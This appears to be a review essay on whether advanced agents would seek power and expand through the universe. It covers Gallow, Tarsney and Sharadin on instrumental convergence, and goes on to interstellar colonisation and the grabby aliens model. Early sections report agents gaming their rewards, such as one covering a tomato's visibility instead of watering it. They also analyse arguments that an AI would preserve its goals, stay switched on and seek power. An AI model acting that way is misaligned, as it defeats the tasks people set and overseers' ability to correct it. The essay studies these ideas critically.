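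There is some evidence that training goes wrong. Thorstad describes an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, which put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent had learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He grants that such errors will continue but notes that these systems were very simple. A machine that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but that should not alarm anyone. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would have to be badly misaligned, for example by giving far too little weight to human disempowerment.

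Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that such a system won't misread an instruction the way AIs do in older stories. It is weaker evidence about what the system would do during a long task, when nobody has asked it a moral question.

### An agent with random desires

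In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow sets aside the question of training. He supposes that we know nothing about the desires of a superintelligent agent called Sia, and models them as a random draw from all possible desires. He then uses decision theory to work out which choices she would probably make.

In Gallow's model, a "world" is a complete way that things might turn out, and Sia's desires give each world a number for how much she likes it. Gallow assumes that the expected number is the same for every world, and that each number is as likely to fall a given distance above this average as below it. He also assumes that we can't learn anything about how much Sia likes one world from how much she likes another.

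Under these assumptions, in any single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is seizing the world's power stations and the other is gardening. This is because every set of desires that favours the first act has an equally likely mirror image that favours the second.

Some biases do appear when Sia has more than two acts available, or when she makes several choices in a row. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act is certain to produce a particular world, its expected utility is simply the number for that world, which could be very high or very low. A gamble spreads its probability over many worlds, and the high and low numbers partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of three or more options, and also more likely to be the worst. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's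 expected utility is proportional to

√(P(W₁)² + P(W₂)² + …)

where P(W) is the probability that the act produces world W. This is 1 for a certain act and 1/2 for an even gamble among four worlds. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of choosing three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. If she keeps them, she gets whichever she likes better. If the values she assigns to the three possible results are independent draws from the same distribution, she has a two-thirds chance of keeping her desires. This supports including goal preservation on Bostrom's list of convergent goals.

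The remaining bias favours acts that allow more choices later. In an example from Gallow, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes and she has to take one eventually, she will take the first only if she prefers it to the other nine, and the chance of that is one in ten. The agent in the four-state example stays on for the same reason.

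Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, new technology or resources. He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. In each round, Sia can stay alive and end the game, or play and run a one-in-six risk of death. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more possible choices, a Sia with random desires is more likely to play than to stop. Improving her own mind may also leave more to chance, since she can't be sure what she would choose afterwards.

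He is equally cautious about whether the biases he does find would endanger people. A world without humans might offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on her. The outcome of an attempt to exterminate humanity would also depend on how people fought back, which is hard to predict.

Gallow adds that one act can be more likely than another without being likely. If asked for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't say either. This is a fair point against the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, though it is less reassuring for anyone deciding whether to build Sia. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. None of these theorems gives a probability for a real machine.

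### More resources than what?

Few people would turn down a billion dollars, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and he would probably fail. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would find resources much less costly to get. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this claim already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

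In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes success more likely, but this requires specifying what the agent would have done otherwise. After finding problems with several fixed baselines, Sharadin settles on a comparison between two actions. Doing X rather than Y promotes a goal if the goal is more likely to be achieved given X than given Y.

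For almost any goal, an agent is more likely to succeed if it acquires extreme resources than if it acquires none. This is alarming only if the agent has no option in between, and people could provide one by guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial, a basic income. It would be more worrying if agents acquired extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but many goals don't call for that. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

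Like Bostrom's paperclip inspector, a maximiser might want the rest of the million as insurance, but only if it had to give up almost nothing to get it. Sharadin makes a similar point about goals for which more resources would always be useful, such as calculating digits of pi. Having vast resources would help, but trying to get them is harder than trying to get moderate ones and may fail in worse ways.

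Sharadin also considers an account in which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. If the goal is to count every grain of sand, counting another grain promotes it, but acquiring a warehouse full of computers doesn't, because no more sand has been counted. This account easily blocks Bostrom's conclusion, but it leaves out most of what people mean by a useful resource, which is something that makes later success more likely. Sharadin accepts that anyone who adds this back will need the comparison between actions again.

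### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney wrote partly in response to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal, and tries to find out which part of the idea can be defended.

He uses decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. At any point in a tree, an agent can obtain various lotteries by following different strategies. Roughly, the agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

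Tarsney then imagines an agent that maximises expected utility, with a random utility function. The random process favours no outcome over any other and rules out no utility function in advance, except that it has no chance of producing an agent that doesn't care what happens. He calls a kind of power weakly convergent if such an agent is always at least as likely to choose more of it as less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose more of it than less, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses more of it with probability 1.

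| Kind of power | Position X gives more power than position Y if … | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | X extends the range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X would include Y's lotteries, and others too, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | X would extend Y's range in every direction after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

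In the simplest case, inclusion, every lottery available in Y is also available in X, so an agent loses nothing by choosing X. Some agents will strictly prefer one of the extra lotteries, which makes X the more likely choice. With interiority, any agent can do better in X, because it can take its best lottery from Y and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

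Survival is at least an example of inclusion, because a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information is another, because the agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power would be examples of interiority if they raised the chance of success for every goal. Tarsney admits that this is a considerable idealisation.

Relabelling makes the comparison more flexible but can weaken the prediction. In one of his examples, one branch offers a single lottery that makes outcome 1 more likely than outcome 2. The other branch offers two lotteries that both make outcome 2 more likely than outcome 1. Outcome 3 has the same chance in all three lotteries. The second branch has more options, but an agent will choose it only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which has a 50% chance of being true if its goals are random.

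These results look more favourable to Bostrom than Gallow's do, mainly because the agents can care about different things. Sia may care about her own acts as well as their results. She might, for instance, prefer not to interrupt her calculation of pi to dismantle humanity. Gallow therefore treats the consequences of two different acts as different worlds, even if they are otherwise the same. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, and the same outcome can follow from different acts, so one set of options can contain another. He acknowledges that no kind of power would be absolutely convergent if agents could have strong feelings about acts themselves, since an agent might detest seeking power. But he thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. The weaker forms of convergence might therefore survive,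 though he leaves this for further work.

### Why no complete ranking exists

In most real choices, each option opens some possibilities that the other closes, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power would let us predict, in every case, which one a random agent would probably choose.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other option lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

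An easily pleased agent gives three of the four outcomes a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0. It will choose to eliminate the bad outcome, because that gives it an expected utility of 1, while raising the probability of one good outcome to 1/2 gives it only 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6.

A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other three a utility of 0. It will choose to raise the probability of the good outcome, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting what it wants, rather than eliminate a bad one, which gives it a 1/3 chance.

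If nearly all agents are easily pleased, a random agent will almost certainly eliminate, whereas if nearly all are hard to please, it will almost certainly raise. Either population fits the assumption that we know nothing about which outcomes an agent favours. So whether we rank one option as giving more power or rank them equal, our prediction will be wrong for at least one of these populations. To predict the choice, we have to know something about what kind of goals the agents have.

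### Absolute power and crowded worlds

The ambiguity disappears if one of the options is absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, it could not do better with any other option. Absolute power is probably unattainable, but an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would do nearly as well. The prediction therefore holds approximately for agents with a good chance of gaining that much power.

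In the four-outcome example, the hard-to-please agent can expect at most 1/2 without absolute power and would get 1 with it. It would therefore gamble on absolute power whenever it had a better than even chance of success, even if failure meant getting 0. The easily pleased agent can already get 1 by eliminating the bad outcome, so it has nothing to gain from absolute power. Tarsney allows for such cases, claiming that near-absolute power will tempt most maximisers unless their prospects are already very good or the costs of seeking it are very high.

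He contrasts this with a crowded world like our own, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Those who seek power usually run serious risks and give up some options, such as a quiet private life. Options in such a world often can't be ranked by power, so the fact that power is a convergent goal may tell us little about what an agent will do. This fits the contrast between Bostrom's machine without rivals and Omohundro's chess robot. The theorems support the prediction most strongly for an agent that could overwhelm everyone else, and much less for one among many of similar strength.

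Even then, an agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend could get any pizza, so in his sense each has absolute power over the order, and one friend's power doesn't reduce another's.

Tarsney finds it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous whenever agents want different things and won't defer to each other. For example, if one friend insists on anchovies and another refuses to have them, only one of them can have the final say. If power is rivalrous, an agent that seeks it will also seek, to some extent, to disempower the others. Tarsney doesn't prove this, and he leaves open when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal.

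## Which goals would not lead to unlimited expansion?

How much power an agent seeks depends partly on its goals, as Tarsney's easily pleased agent illustrates. Several kinds of goal might keep an agent from expanding without limit. Some reduce its desire for resources, while others only make it unwilling to take them from anyone else. An agent with the second kind could still fill every empty star system it could reach.

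### Satiable goals

A satiable goal is one that limited resources can satisfy fully or almost fully, such as keeping one village fed. Bostrom's agent, whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, would go on gathering resources indefinitely only if it didn't mind doing so at all. An agent with a satiable goal and even a slight preference for leaving distant matter alone would not want more resources.

Whether an agent would expand without limit therefore depends on its whole set of goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation. Staying switched on may help with one of an agent's goals, but we can't infer that the agent will try to stay on unless we know its other goals and how much weight it gives them. The same is true of seeking resources, though looking at the whole set isn't always reassuring. An agent with ten satiable goals and one insatiable goal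 can turn all its effort to the insatiable one once it has met the others, even if it gives that goal very little weight.

A society can also have an unlimited demand for resources even if each of its members wants only a limited amount. If each person needs only a house and a garden, but the society always welcomes more people, its total demand for land has no limit.

### Deadlines and places

Suppose an agent cares only about how many paperclips are on its home planet a hundred years from now. Matter more than 50 light-years away is useless to it, because nothing could travel out and bring the matter back in time. If its ships fly at a tenth of the speed of light, the limit is five light-years. Only the very nearest stars are that close to Earth.

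A deadline protects distant civilisations by limiting how far the agent has reason to go for resources, but it doesn't make the agent less willing to take them, and it may make things worse for nearby civilisations. An agent with plenty of time can wait for a rich site that is slow to develop, whereas one in a hurry has more reason to use whatever is nearest, including other people's property.

Limiting a goal to one place protects less against expansion than limiting it in time. In Bostrom's example, an agent that cares only about its home planet still wants distant matter for computers and defences. A computer 1,000 light-years away would take at least 2,000 years to answer a question, so the agent would do better to bring the matter home. But it might also want a wide defensive zone, and its neighbours might already live there. Limiting the goal in both place and time works better, since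 an agent that cares about one planet for one century has no use for most of the galaxy.

### Rules and concern for others

An agent with a rule against theft may want resources just as much as one without it, and can still trade for them or settle empty space. A society that obeyed the rule perfectly could occupy every free star system around a younger neighbour and leave it nowhere to grow.

The protection also depends on how the agent treats the rule. Omohundro's chess robot treats a rule as an obstacle and looks for a way around it. An agent that dislikes theft for its own sake won't look for loopholes in the same way, but if its dislike has only a finite weight, a large enough prize will outweigh it. No prize can outweigh an absolute rule, but the rule still has to be about the agent's own conduct. An agent that wanted to minimise theft in the universe might conquer its neighbours to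 stop them from stealing.

An agent that cares about other beings may want more resources, because it could then help more of them. Its concern makes it less willing to take what others have only if that concern includes their interest in keeping it. In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Ćirković (2008) extends this concern to planets with only simple life, since colonists would probably have to replace the local ecosystem with their own. He mentions that NASA changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft to avoid any chance of contaminating Jupiter's moon Europa. A civilisation with similar scruples would leave living worlds alone, but could still use asteroids, lifeless planets and stars.

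### How the shape of values affects the appetite for war

An agent that always wants more may still be unwilling to gamble for it. Suppose two civilisations dispute a region. One of them can have half of it for certain, or fight, with a 60% chance of getting all of it and a 40% chance of getting nothing. Assume that fighting destroys nothing and that neither side has anything else at stake. Let x be the share this civilisation gets, and let the whole region be worth 1.

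| How the civilisation values a share x | Half for certain | 60% chance of everything | It fights if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the whole region, and less is worthless | 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| Linear: x | 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Square root: √x | 0.71 | 0.6 | 71% |
| Half is enough, and more adds nothing | 1 | 0.6 | Never |

A civilisation with linear value gambles because the second half of the region is worth as much to it as the first. If value follows a square root, the civilisation takes the certain half, since the first half is worth 0.71 and the second only 0.29. The first and last rows both describe satiable goals. A civilisation that has enough won't fight for more, but one that needs slightly more than it can get peacefully may fight even when it is very likely to lose.

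Square-root value is a limited safeguard because it applies to the civilisation's total holdings. Suppose the civilisation already owns another region of the same size, which the war doesn't put at risk. Accepting half of the disputed region gives it √1.5, or about 1.22. Fighting gives it 0.6 × √2 + 0.4 × √1, or about 1.25, so it fights. As a civilisation grows, each new dispute becomes small compared with what it already has, and its values become almost linear over the amount at stake. It stays cautious only about wars in which it could lose a large part of its territory.

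This kind of caution also does little to protect weaker civilisations. A civilisation that values resources by their square root and has a 95% chance of winning would attack even in the original example. Diminishing value makes a civilisation less willing to fight for resources at uncertain odds, but does not eliminate its desire for them.

### Reasons to stay small

Ćirković doubts that advanced civilisations would want to expand at all. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading from star to star, with a "city-state", which stays in or near its home system and concentrates on using its resources more efficiently. A city-state might still send out tiny probes to watch the galaxy, as Greek cities kept agents and scouts abroad.

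Much of his case concerns motives. He expects advanced civilisations to become postbiological, made up of machines or of minds running on computers. Such beings would have no genes to pass on and no ecological niche to fill, so they would lack the biological reasons for colonising. He also thinks they would prefer digital environments, which they could shape as they liked. They wouldn't even have to leave when their star ran out of fuel. Nuclear fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and he estimates that the gravitational field of the dead star holds at least ten times as much.

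This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that life must spread because it always has, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose argument doesn't rely on biological urges. A machine calculating digits of pi could still use another star, even though it has no desire to reproduce. Greater efficiency doesn't remove the reason to expand either, because it lets an agent with an insatiable goal get more out of every extra tonne of matter.

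Ćirković's practical reasons against expansion apply to more kinds of agent. Long delays and limited bandwidth make a scattered civilisation inefficient. Conquest uses up resources, especially if the inhabitants resist, and a government could turn the forces it builds for conquest against its own citizens. Bostrom similarly allows in a footnote that a world government unsure of its stability might avoid technologies that would make rebellion easier.

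Distant colonies would be hard to control. A colony 100 light-years away would receive orders a century after they were sent, and by then it may want something else. The founders would have equipped a possible rival. A civilisation that cares who controls the future could therefore have reason never to send out colonies.

But drifting goals don't necessarily stop an expansion that has already begun. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, extends a model that Geoffrey Landis published in 1998. In Landis's model, each new colony has a one-in-three chance of being willing to found further colonies, and it never changes its mind. On a grid where each site has six neighbours, the expansion eventually stops, because colonies that don't want to expand surround those that do. Wiley gave every colony a 1% chance of changing its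 mind at each time step. Some of the surrounding colonies then began to expand, so the expansion resumed. In his model, colonies eventually fill every site at any rate of change above zero. If colonies could only lose interest in expansion and never regain it, the expansion could still die out.

### Can growth last?

Expansion may also fail for reasons unrelated to a civilisation's goals. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that exponential or similarly fast growth "is not a sustainable development pattern for intelligent civilizations". On Earth, such growth eventually runs into limited resources, which they say probably contributed to a population collapse on Easter Island. The !Kung San of the Kalahari, by contrast, have grown slowly. Haqq-Misra and Baum infer that fast-growing civilisations elsewhere may either slow down or collapse.

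Simple geometry supports part of this. Suppose a civilisation's population grows by 1% a year and the space per person stays the same. Its volume must also grow by 1% a year, and its radius by about a third of 1%. When the radius reaches 300 light-years, the frontier has to move outwards by one light-year a year, which is the speed of light. Colin McInnes called this limit the "light cage" and calculated that a civilisation starting from a sphere the size of Earth would reach it in about 8,000 years. Wiley repeated the calculation with a more realistic frontier speed of 5% of the speed of light and found that the civilisation would reach its limit at a radius of 15 light-years, after about 7,000 years.

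Exponential growth has to end early, but a civilisation can keep expanding after it does. It could stabilise its population at home and still move its frontier outwards at a steady speed. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that slow-growing civilisations might be able to colonise space, that the limits to exponential growth may lie beyond a single planet, and that sustained exponential growth may turn out to be possible.

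Wiley adds that a collapse in one star system might not spread to others. He imagines a system that can launch one ship with 200 colonists every 20 years. If it divided them among four neighbouring systems, each would receive 50 people, hardly enough to overwhelm a solar system. He admits that the estimate is very rough and that a computerised species could send far more. But if star systems are this isolated, every new colony improves the chance that some part of the civilisation survives.

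### Would a rational agent keep its goals?

A colonisation project that lasts for millions of years depends on somebody continuing to want it. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect a rational agent to protect its goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve a goal that it keeps. Bostrom allows that an agent might still change its goals, for example by adopting the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or by deleting part of a complicated goal to save storage space.

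Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, make the more radical objection that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. By rationality they mean taking suitable means to whatever ends one has. In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. On Monday there was no cake to eat, and on Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so they conclude that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had at the time.

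A critic in a discussion of the paper on the web forum LessWrong gives another example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and knows she won't get one. The paper's answer is that by the time Marian fails, she will no longer care about the wall. But the critic's charge is that she neglects a necessary means to her goal now, whatever she cares about later.

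The critic seems right about an agent that uses its present goal to judge the whole future. A paperclip maximiser that can make ten paperclips a year for a thousand years will make 10,000 if it keeps its goal, but only ten if it drops the goal after a year. Southan agrees in the discussion that preserving a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but says the paper claims only that changing goals is consistent with means-end rationality, not that agents will do it. An agent might also have a different kind of goal, one that accepts updates. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) formally defines such goals, including some that lead an agent to create only other agents that also accept updates.

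If Southan and colleagues are right, we can't infer from a civilisation's rationality that an expander will still be expanding in a million years, or that a peaceful neighbour will stay peaceful. To predict either, we would need to know how the civilisation stores and copies its goals. Wiley thinks that probes could copy digital information accurately enough to make harmful errors very unlikely during the exploration of a whole galaxy.

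### The selection argument

Even if most civilisations stay small, those that don't may end up with most of the territory. If 99 of a hundred civilisations stay in their home systems and one settles a thousand, that one holds 91% of the inhabited systems. This requires only that the expander keeps going and that nobody stops it. The same reasoning answers Ćirković's historical point that there have been no more than two dozen empires in human history against countless city-states, because the number of states is a poor guide to who held the most land.

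In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) makes the stronger claim that competition would shape what the colonists themselves want. In his model, colonies send small ships, called seeds, to unclaimed star systems, and the first to arrive gets the system. If a colony launches N seeds and on average one in A survives the journey, it founds an average of N/A new colonies. At the leading edge of the expansion, this average settles at 1. If it were higher, some colonists could leave sooner or take more risks to fly faster, and still have enough descendants to pull ahead of everyone else.

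The colonists at the front therefore end up being those who value staying there. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. If colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they would rather catch up than build a lasting civilisation.

Selection can favour fast colonists only if colonists differ in what they want and their descendants inherit those differences. Both conditions depend on how accurately probes copy their goals. If the copying is perfect, a single civilisation's colonies never begin to differ, and those at the frontier will still pursue the founders' goals. If the goals change too much with each copy, fast colonists won't reliably have fast descendants.

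Selection also needs many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many chances to act, whereas a civilisation that sends probes directly to distant targets would have few generations. Crossing 100,000 light-years takes 10,000 generations in ten-light-year hops, but only one in a direct flight.

The argument also fails if somebody can police the colonists. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed systems, since it is hard to catch a ship already travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Enforcement would probably have to begin before the ships left. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, accepts that the mix of colonists will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Ćirković mentions Parkinson's suggestion that efficient city-states might restrain a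 neighbour that tried to become an empire.

Selection might favour restraint. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) proposes that evolution pushes societies towards cooperation. In *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2014), Starling and Forgan simulated a galaxy in which some civilisations exploit their planets like parasites and others live in balance with theirs. Without travel between stars, the most balanced civilisations outnumbered the most exploitative by about five to one, because exploiters were more likely to destroy themselves. When ships could reach about 30 kilometres a second, less than twice the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, exploiters became the most numerous, and at about 300 kilometres a second they dominated.

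That reversal results partly from the simulation's design, in which only exploiters colonised other stars, and the more exploitative they were, the faster they travelled. A civilisation that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy lives could also order its probes to travel as fast as possible and build homes only after claiming everything within reach. Competition for speed would then do little to eliminate kinder final goals.

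Fast colonists also aren't necessarily hostile. Hanson models colonists racing for empty systems and leaves out differences in how hard a system is to defend, so his model doesn't show whether they would attack an inhabited planet or fly past it to the next empty star.

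## When would expanding civilisations meet, and what does the quiet sky tell us?

Probes could cross a galaxy in much less time than galaxies have existed, but the nearest other expanding civilisation may be in a different galaxy. Whether and when two expanding civilisations meet therefore depends on whether any can travel between galaxies, and on how many try.

### Travelling between galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also reach other galaxies, because the main difference between the two trips is a longer wait between speeding up and slowing down. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task a person can do.

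The traveller is a self-replicating probe. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, yet it grows into a large structure that makes more acorns, so Armstrong and Sandberg think it reasonable to assume a replicator of 30 grams, including its computer and arms. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, roughly the mass of a cautious design from 1980. The probe also has to carry a rocket and fuel to slow down at its destination, so it can be far heavier than the replicator alone. It needs no fuel for the launch because a machine at home launches it, such as a long barrel that accelerates it with magnetic fields.

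The energy comes from a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors around a star. Armstrong and Sandberg propose dismantling Mercury to build one around the Sun. Robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use the power to mine material for more collectors, which then power more mining. If each round takes five years, dismantling the planet takes 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.

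The swarm turns a third of the sunlight into useful power, and the launcher loses half of that. The table shows how long the swarm would take to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. These times assume two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, where a speck of dust could destroy a probe.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to supply the energy |
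|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

With a 500-tonne replicator, the times rise to between about 900 and 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journey. Energy therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their figures for dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. If there were ten times as many large dust particles, probes would struggle to get beyond our local group of galaxies. They also accept that there may be an unknown limit on how long a machine can keep working, and a flight could last billions of years.

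A civilisation could expand even if only some of its members wanted to. One group might want to spread life, and another might want to escape from its government. The government could respond by sending "police probes" everywhere first. A civilisation with no use for distant galaxies might also claim them to keep a rival out. So even an agent with a satiable goal has a reason to expand if it is worried enough about others.

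### The limit set by cosmic expansion

No civilisation could claim everything it can see, because the expansion of space is speeding up and distant galaxies will eventually recede too fast for any ship to catch.

Cosmologists handle this by measuring distances on a map that grows with the universe, so that galaxies stay roughly where they are on it. Let a(t) be the scale of the universe at time t, with a = 1 today. A frontier that passes the local galaxies at speed v covers a map distance of

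r = ∫ v dt / a(t)

As a(t) grows, each further billion years of travel adds less to r. In the far future, a(t) grows almost exponentially, so r never exceeds a fixed limit. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) puts this limit at about 16.7 billion light-years for a light signal sent today. An expander moving at half the speed of light could get half as far and claim an eighth of the volume. If two such expanders started today more than 16.7 billion light-years apart, they would never meet.

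Armstrong and Sandberg's probes don't travel as far as Olson's because they coast. As space expands, a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies it passes, so one launched at half the speed of light travels only about 4 billion light-years. Olson's expanders stop at galaxies along the way and launch new probes at full speed, which roughly doubles the range.

The limit also gives an expander a reason to hurry, since some galaxies pass out of reach while it waits.

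### Borders between two expanders

Olson works out where the border would form between two civilisations that expand at the same speed and neither share nor fight. Whichever reached a galaxy first would keep all of it. He expects the border to be thin, because probes could fill a galaxy faster than they could travel between galaxies.

If both civilisations start at the same time, the border is a plane halfway between them. If one starts earlier, it already controls a sphere of some radius R when the other sets out. They then arrive at the same time at every point that is R further from the first civilisation's home than from the second's. These points form a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the latecomer.

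Suppose that humanity sees another civilisation 3 billion light-years away, just beginning to expand, and sets out at once. The light that brings the news has a head start only over a slow frontier. If the other civilisation expands at 90% of the speed of light, it has already covered 90% of the distance to us by the time we see it start. Olson's formula for the latecomer's final volume gives these results:

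| Speed of both (share of light speed) | Latecomer's volume, compared with having no rival | Latecomer's volume, compared with all that light could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 4.4% |
| 75% | 16% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 6% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Faster ships help the latecomer up to about 75% of the speed of light. Beyond that, the other side's head start outweighs the benefit. The distance at which we see the other civilisation makes surprisingly little difference. Over a wide range of speeds, the final volumes for a sighting just outside our supercluster and one 8 billion light-years away differ by less than a factor of two.

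If a latecomer saw two early expanders, 90 degrees apart in the sky and each 3 billion light-years away, it would be enclosed on every side at expansion speeds above about 76% of the speed of light. A civilisation left with 6% of what it could have had might not respect the border. Olson's geometry shows only how much it could gain by disputing that border.

### The grabby aliens model

To estimate when expanding civilisations would meet, we need to know how common they are. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to infer this from three facts about humanity, using a model with three parameters. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the territory it controls and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. No civilisation like ours can arise inside that territory.

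The first is a power n, which describes how the chance of advanced life grows with time. Suppose evolution must complete n hard steps, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times more likely. On the rare planets that succeed, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap after the last one. Earth has a window of about 5.4 billion years for complex life to develop. About 1.1 billion remain, which suggests four steps, but life appeared after only about 0.4 billion, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and three to twelve as a plausible range.

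The second parameter is how often grabby civilisations appear. Hanson and colleagues treat today's date as a typical date for one to begin, because humanity might give rise to one fairly soon. This reasoning doesn't require humanity to become grabby.

The third is the speed of expansion, which they infer from the empty sky. Slow expanders would appear as patches much larger than the full moon, and we see none. If fast expanders had started anywhere we could see, they would probably have reached Earth already, and we would not be here to see them. The model therefore strongly disfavours speeds below a third of the speed of light, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby aliens, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

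On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, including many small ones. At the model's galaxy density, that is a region roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light-years across. The table gives the time until our descendants would meet a grabby civilisation in two of the paper's scenarios.

| Scenario | 1% chance of contact within | 25% chance within | 75% chance within |
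|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of light, n = 6 | 19 million years | 490 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Three quarters of the speed of light, n = 12 | 6 million years | 190 million years | 880 million years |

Hanson and colleagues offer the model as an explanation for why humanity seems to have appeared so early. Most stars are smaller than the Sun and last far longer. If their planets are habitable, the hard steps on the way to advanced life make it much more likely to arise there, and nearly all of it should appear long after today. But if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that arises independently has to do so before they arrive.

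The model doesn't specify whether grabby civilisations fight or live in peace where their borders meet. It also allows for quiet civilisations that don't expand. Hanson and colleagues estimate that even one quiet civilisation would have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 of them turn grabby.

### Objections to the model

The astronomer David Kipping objected in a video that nobody knows whether hard steps exist. Hanson quotes and answers this and two other criticisms from the video in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. In their account, complex life could not arise until Earth's surface became suitable, and each development followed once conditions allowed it. If so, we can infer little about n from the timing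 of events on Earth, and life like ours may be common.

Hanson replies that this makes it a coincidence that the wait took about half of the Sun's lifetime. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) adds that hard steps offer the simplest explanation for why we see no other intelligent life. That is a fair argument, but using the silence to support hard steps and then treating it as new evidence about the speed of expanders would count it twice.

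Kipping also suggests that small stars may not support advanced life at all. In that case humanity would not be early, and the puzzle would disappear. Hanson accepts this possibility, but thinks ocean-covered planets would escape most of the problems small stars cause. He objects more strongly to Kipping's further view that intelligence is common but almost never leads to expansion. He finds such a tiny chance of expansion hard to believe, and thinks it would be very bad news about our future.

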